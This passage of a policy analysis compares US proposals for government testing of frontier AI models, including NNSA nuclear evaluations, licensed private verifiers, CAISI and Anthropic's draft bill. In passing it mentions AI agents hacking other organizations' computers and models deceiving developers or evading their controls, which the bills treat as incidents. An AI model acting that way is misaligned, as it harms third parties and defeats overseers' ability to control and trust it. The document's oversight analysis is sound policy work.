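A company that delayed would be harder to deal with than one that refused. It could offer the public version of its model, with refusal training and filters, and argue that this is enough for a meaningful evaluation. The laboratory would want a version without safeguards, on a computer cleared for secret questions. The sponsors' phrase could support either position, and without a penalty or a deadline the company would lose little by arguing for months.

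The mild approach has legal advantages. A law without a release ban is hard to attack as a prior restraint on speech, and a company that faces no fine can dispute a request without risking ruin. If Congress later wanted a stronger duty, it could let the department seek a court order, with fines only for companies that disobeyed it.

Deseret News also reported that the tests would take place before public deployment. That timing is only an aim if the bill does not stop a company from releasing its model before receiving the laboratory's findings.

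### How it compares with S. 2938

Maloy and Jacobs kept much of the Hawley-Blumenthal program and narrowed it.

| | ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | S. 2938 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the program | NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, using the national laboratories | The Secretary of Energy; no mention of NNSA or the laboratories |
| Dangers | Nuclear | Weaponization, loss of control, scheming, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets |
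| Developers covered | Those that have invested at least $2 billion in five years, with a compute threshold as well | Anyone developing a system above 10^26 operations |
| What they provide | Secure access and necessary technical information | Code, training data, weights and other material on request |
| Trade secrets | Protection promised | No provision |
| Refusal | No penalty or release ban in the published accounts | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on deployment |
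| First report to Congress | Within a year, on risks and whether to legislate | Within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight |
| Life of the program | Seven years | Seven years |

The narrower list of dangers suits the laboratories' skills, since their nuclear physicists can judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. No laboratory can test a model for its effect on competition. However, a program limited to that list would miss the kind of incident that alarmed Congress in 2026, when AI agents hacked into other organizations' computers.

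Jacobs's office promised "strong protections" for trade secrets without describing them. A company's lawyers would look for rules on how long the laboratory may keep a copy of the model, who else in government may see it, and who pays if it leaks. A company might also resist testing for fear that the results would help a prosecutor prove it knew its model generated Restricted Data. A promise not to prosecute companies over required tests would remove much of that worry.

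### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill took its core provisions on frontier oversight from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released about seven weeks earlier. That draft also proposed a voluntary federal program for testing models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

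Under U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private verifiers would assess very large developers for catastrophic risk. Private verification is a way to get compulsory outside review without building a large federal testing staff. It also differs from S. 2938 in that the government would be able to stop deployment of a dangerous model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

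The bill's definitions limit what verifiers would look for. They exclude harm from information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, harm from lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The first exclusion is hard to apply in nuclear matters because someone has to say whether the public version is correct, and a government expert who does so publicly may reveal a secret.

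A private verifier would also lack the clearances to hold a classified nuclear test set. It could hire Los Alamos under a strategic partnership project, or the Energy Department could run the test itself and give the verifier an unclassified result. The verifier would have to take that result on trust.

The laboratories are unlikely to become verifiers. The rules for government research centers run by contractors bar them from using their special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The department also accepts outside work only if private facilities are inadequate, a condition that would be harder to meet for cyber and biological work once Congress had licensed private testers. The laboratories' clearest remaining role would be nuclear testing.

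The bill also defines a "critical safety incident". The term covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, except in a test designed to bring out such behavior. The ATOMIC Act's definition, at least as Deseret News reported it, has no such exception for nuclear scheming, so NNSA could end up reporting its own successful tests to Congress as incidents. The FRONTIER Act also counts theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, as a critical safety incident.

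In November Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that she might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also broaden developers' duties to report safety incidents and require them to disclose, and submit to audits of, any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build new models with little human help).

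That last addition would bring reviewers closer to companies' work on unreleased models. S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act cover that work less well. The ban in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, applies only when a system leaves its developer's custody. The ATOMIC Act's program would examine a model's nuclear knowledge and behavior, not how its developer uses it to build the next model.

### Putting CAISI into law

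H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte sponsors with Ted Lieu, would give a statutory basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Section 101 covers the center, and the next sections cover American participation in international standards bodies and a pilot program to support standards meetings. A Senate bill, S. 3952, also concerns the center.

Putting CAISI into law would keep a Secretary of Commerce from abolishing it and give Congress a program to fund. A statute could also specify whom it reports to, which matters now that White House officials have taken an interest in its findings. But submitting models would still be voluntary for developers unless Congress also required it.

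The laboratories would probably lose the least under this approach. CAISI already chairs the taskforce that brings in ten national laboratories, and the Energy Department leads on nuclear tests under its 2024 memorandum with Commerce. A permanent CAISI would make that arrangement more stable, and NNSA could keep testing models that Commerce had obtained. The laboratories' access would still depend on Commerce's negotiations.

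### The Senate draft and Anthropic's own bill

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, according to The News International. Their September talks reportedly centered on government auditors who would work under the Secretary of Commerce. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, these auditors would be federal employees, so the government could clear them to see secret results from nuclear-related tests. But auditors with a broad remit would still need others to write and grade the test questions, and the people who can do that for warheads mostly work for NNSA and its laboratories.

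Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft of its own, which Politico disclosed on October 16. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described it, the process would work like this:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
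2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. Commerce may ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge may order the suspension only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Nuclear weapons are missing from the draft's list, although Anthropic has worked with NNSA on nuclear risks since 2024. The company may regard the nuclear danger as remote or already covered by secrecy law. The omission would keep the weapons laboratories' special knowledge out of the only process that could stop a release.

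Under the draft, no other part of the government could halt work on a model, its release or its use inside the company. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this after the export controls of June. But the clause could conflict with the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is about to reveal Restricted Data. If a model were about to disclose a weapon design, the government would have to argue that the Attorney General still had that power.

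Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be among the companies the law regulated, which is a reason to examine the law's thresholds carefully. A model that gave real help with a weapon over several months might not pose an *imminent* risk until the weapon was nearly finished, and by then the evaluator's 72 hours would be a small part of the delay. But requiring a judge would answer several of the constitutional objections to letting an agency block a release by itself.

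The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Democrats have resisted such provisions, and this disagreement could keep a testing bill from passing even though it has little to do with who runs the tests.

### Two proposals from November

On November 19, Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their models. The government could impose civil penalties and would have a "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws.

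This is very different from the ATOMIC Act, which two of the three sponsors had introduced less than four months earlier. In the summer, Maloy's aide had said research should come first and guardrails later. By November, Maloy was sponsoring penalties, although no laboratory had yet run a test under the act. Beyer cited recent AI incidents and experts' warnings as reasons for the urgency.

Maloy described the outside check as "an outside set of eyes" on companies' work, which could mean a federal laboratory, CAISI or a licensed firm. The phrase "Federal Evaluations" in the bill's name suggests that the government would do at least some of the evaluating. Beyer said the three were still taking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees that would handle it. They could add the ATOMIC Act's program to the new bill as its nuclear chapter. The SAFE AI Act's penalties could then provide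 the enforcement that the program seems to lack.

The other November proposal, an unsigned paper called *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would instead have the Energy Department's laboratories join NIST and the defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies in writing a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.

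The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels, which helps explain why the laboratories belong in the group. The department assigns a nuclear facility to a category largely by the amount and type of radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. But an AI model has to be tested before anyone can place it on such a scale. The government would then use the scale to decide what to do with the test result.

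The paper proposes that federal examiners do the testing inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do, with full access to facilities and models. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. They could see models that a company uses internally and never releases, and they would have months instead of the 30 days in Trump's June order. They could not bring secret nuclear questions unless the company had a cleared computer, so a weapons laboratory would still have to run that part of the testing.

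| Plan | Who tests | Compulsory? | Likely role for the national laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATOMIC Act | NNSA and the laboratories | A duty, with no penalty in the published accounts | They run the tests, on nuclear risks only |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, for very large developers | Classified nuclear work for verifiers or the government |
| CAISI in law (H.R. 8516) | Commerce Department | Not through CAISI's existence alone | Nuclear tests under the 2024 memorandum |
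| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Reportedly government auditors under Commerce | Not settled in public | Expert help to the auditors |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers, then registered evaluators | Yes | Little, since nuclear weapons are not a listed risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline | An outside checker | Yes, with civil penalties | Not settled in public |
| Unsigned framework | Federal examiners inside companies | Yes | Help to set hazard levels |

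### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The annual defense act is the usual way to get a small program through Congress, and it especially suits the ATOMIC Act because it also authorizes NNSA's work. In November, however, the fight over AI in the fiscal 2027 bill was about chips. Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were circulating language from four bills on chip exports and related controls. One of them, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions.

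A scandal gave the chip proposals their momentum. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned on November 12, and the company reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its board. Chip controls affect who can train a powerful model but do not give anyone the right to test one.

The House Armed Services Committee's earlier draft would have let NNSA sign flexible agreements with AI companies more quickly, which would help a laboratory only if the developer was willing to cooperate. Neither that provision nor the chip proposals would create an evaluation program or require a company to submit a model. If the final act goes no further on AI models, NNSA will have the same power over private models at the start of 2027 as it had in 2025.

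### What the new majorities might do

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lau and colleagues reported majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

By early December, Democrats had mostly promised investigations. They planned oversight of the chip scandal, companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Outside groups have asked for more. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

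Committee rivalry could slow a testing law as much as party conflict. In October, Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, would not rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI and lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A select committee could draft one bill covering Commerce's testers and NNSA's laboratories. Without one, the split that produced the separate Senate bills of 2024 will probably continue. The Commerce committees would favor CAISI or private verifiers, and whoever writes the defense bill would handle the weapons laboratories.

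Maria Cantwell has been the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and Jack Reed on Armed Services, and seniority usually decides who becomes chair. Cantwell's committee approved the TEST AI Act in 2024. That year Reed cosponsored Mitt Romney's bill, the first that would have let the government block a model's release. If Reed becomes chair of Armed Services, a supporter of strong testing laws will lead the committee that authorizes NNSA.

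Democrats may also need Republican votes to pass a testing bill. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has two Democratic leaders, Beyer and George Whitesides, and a Republican one, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills. With 56 votes, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces" and might veto a testing bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.
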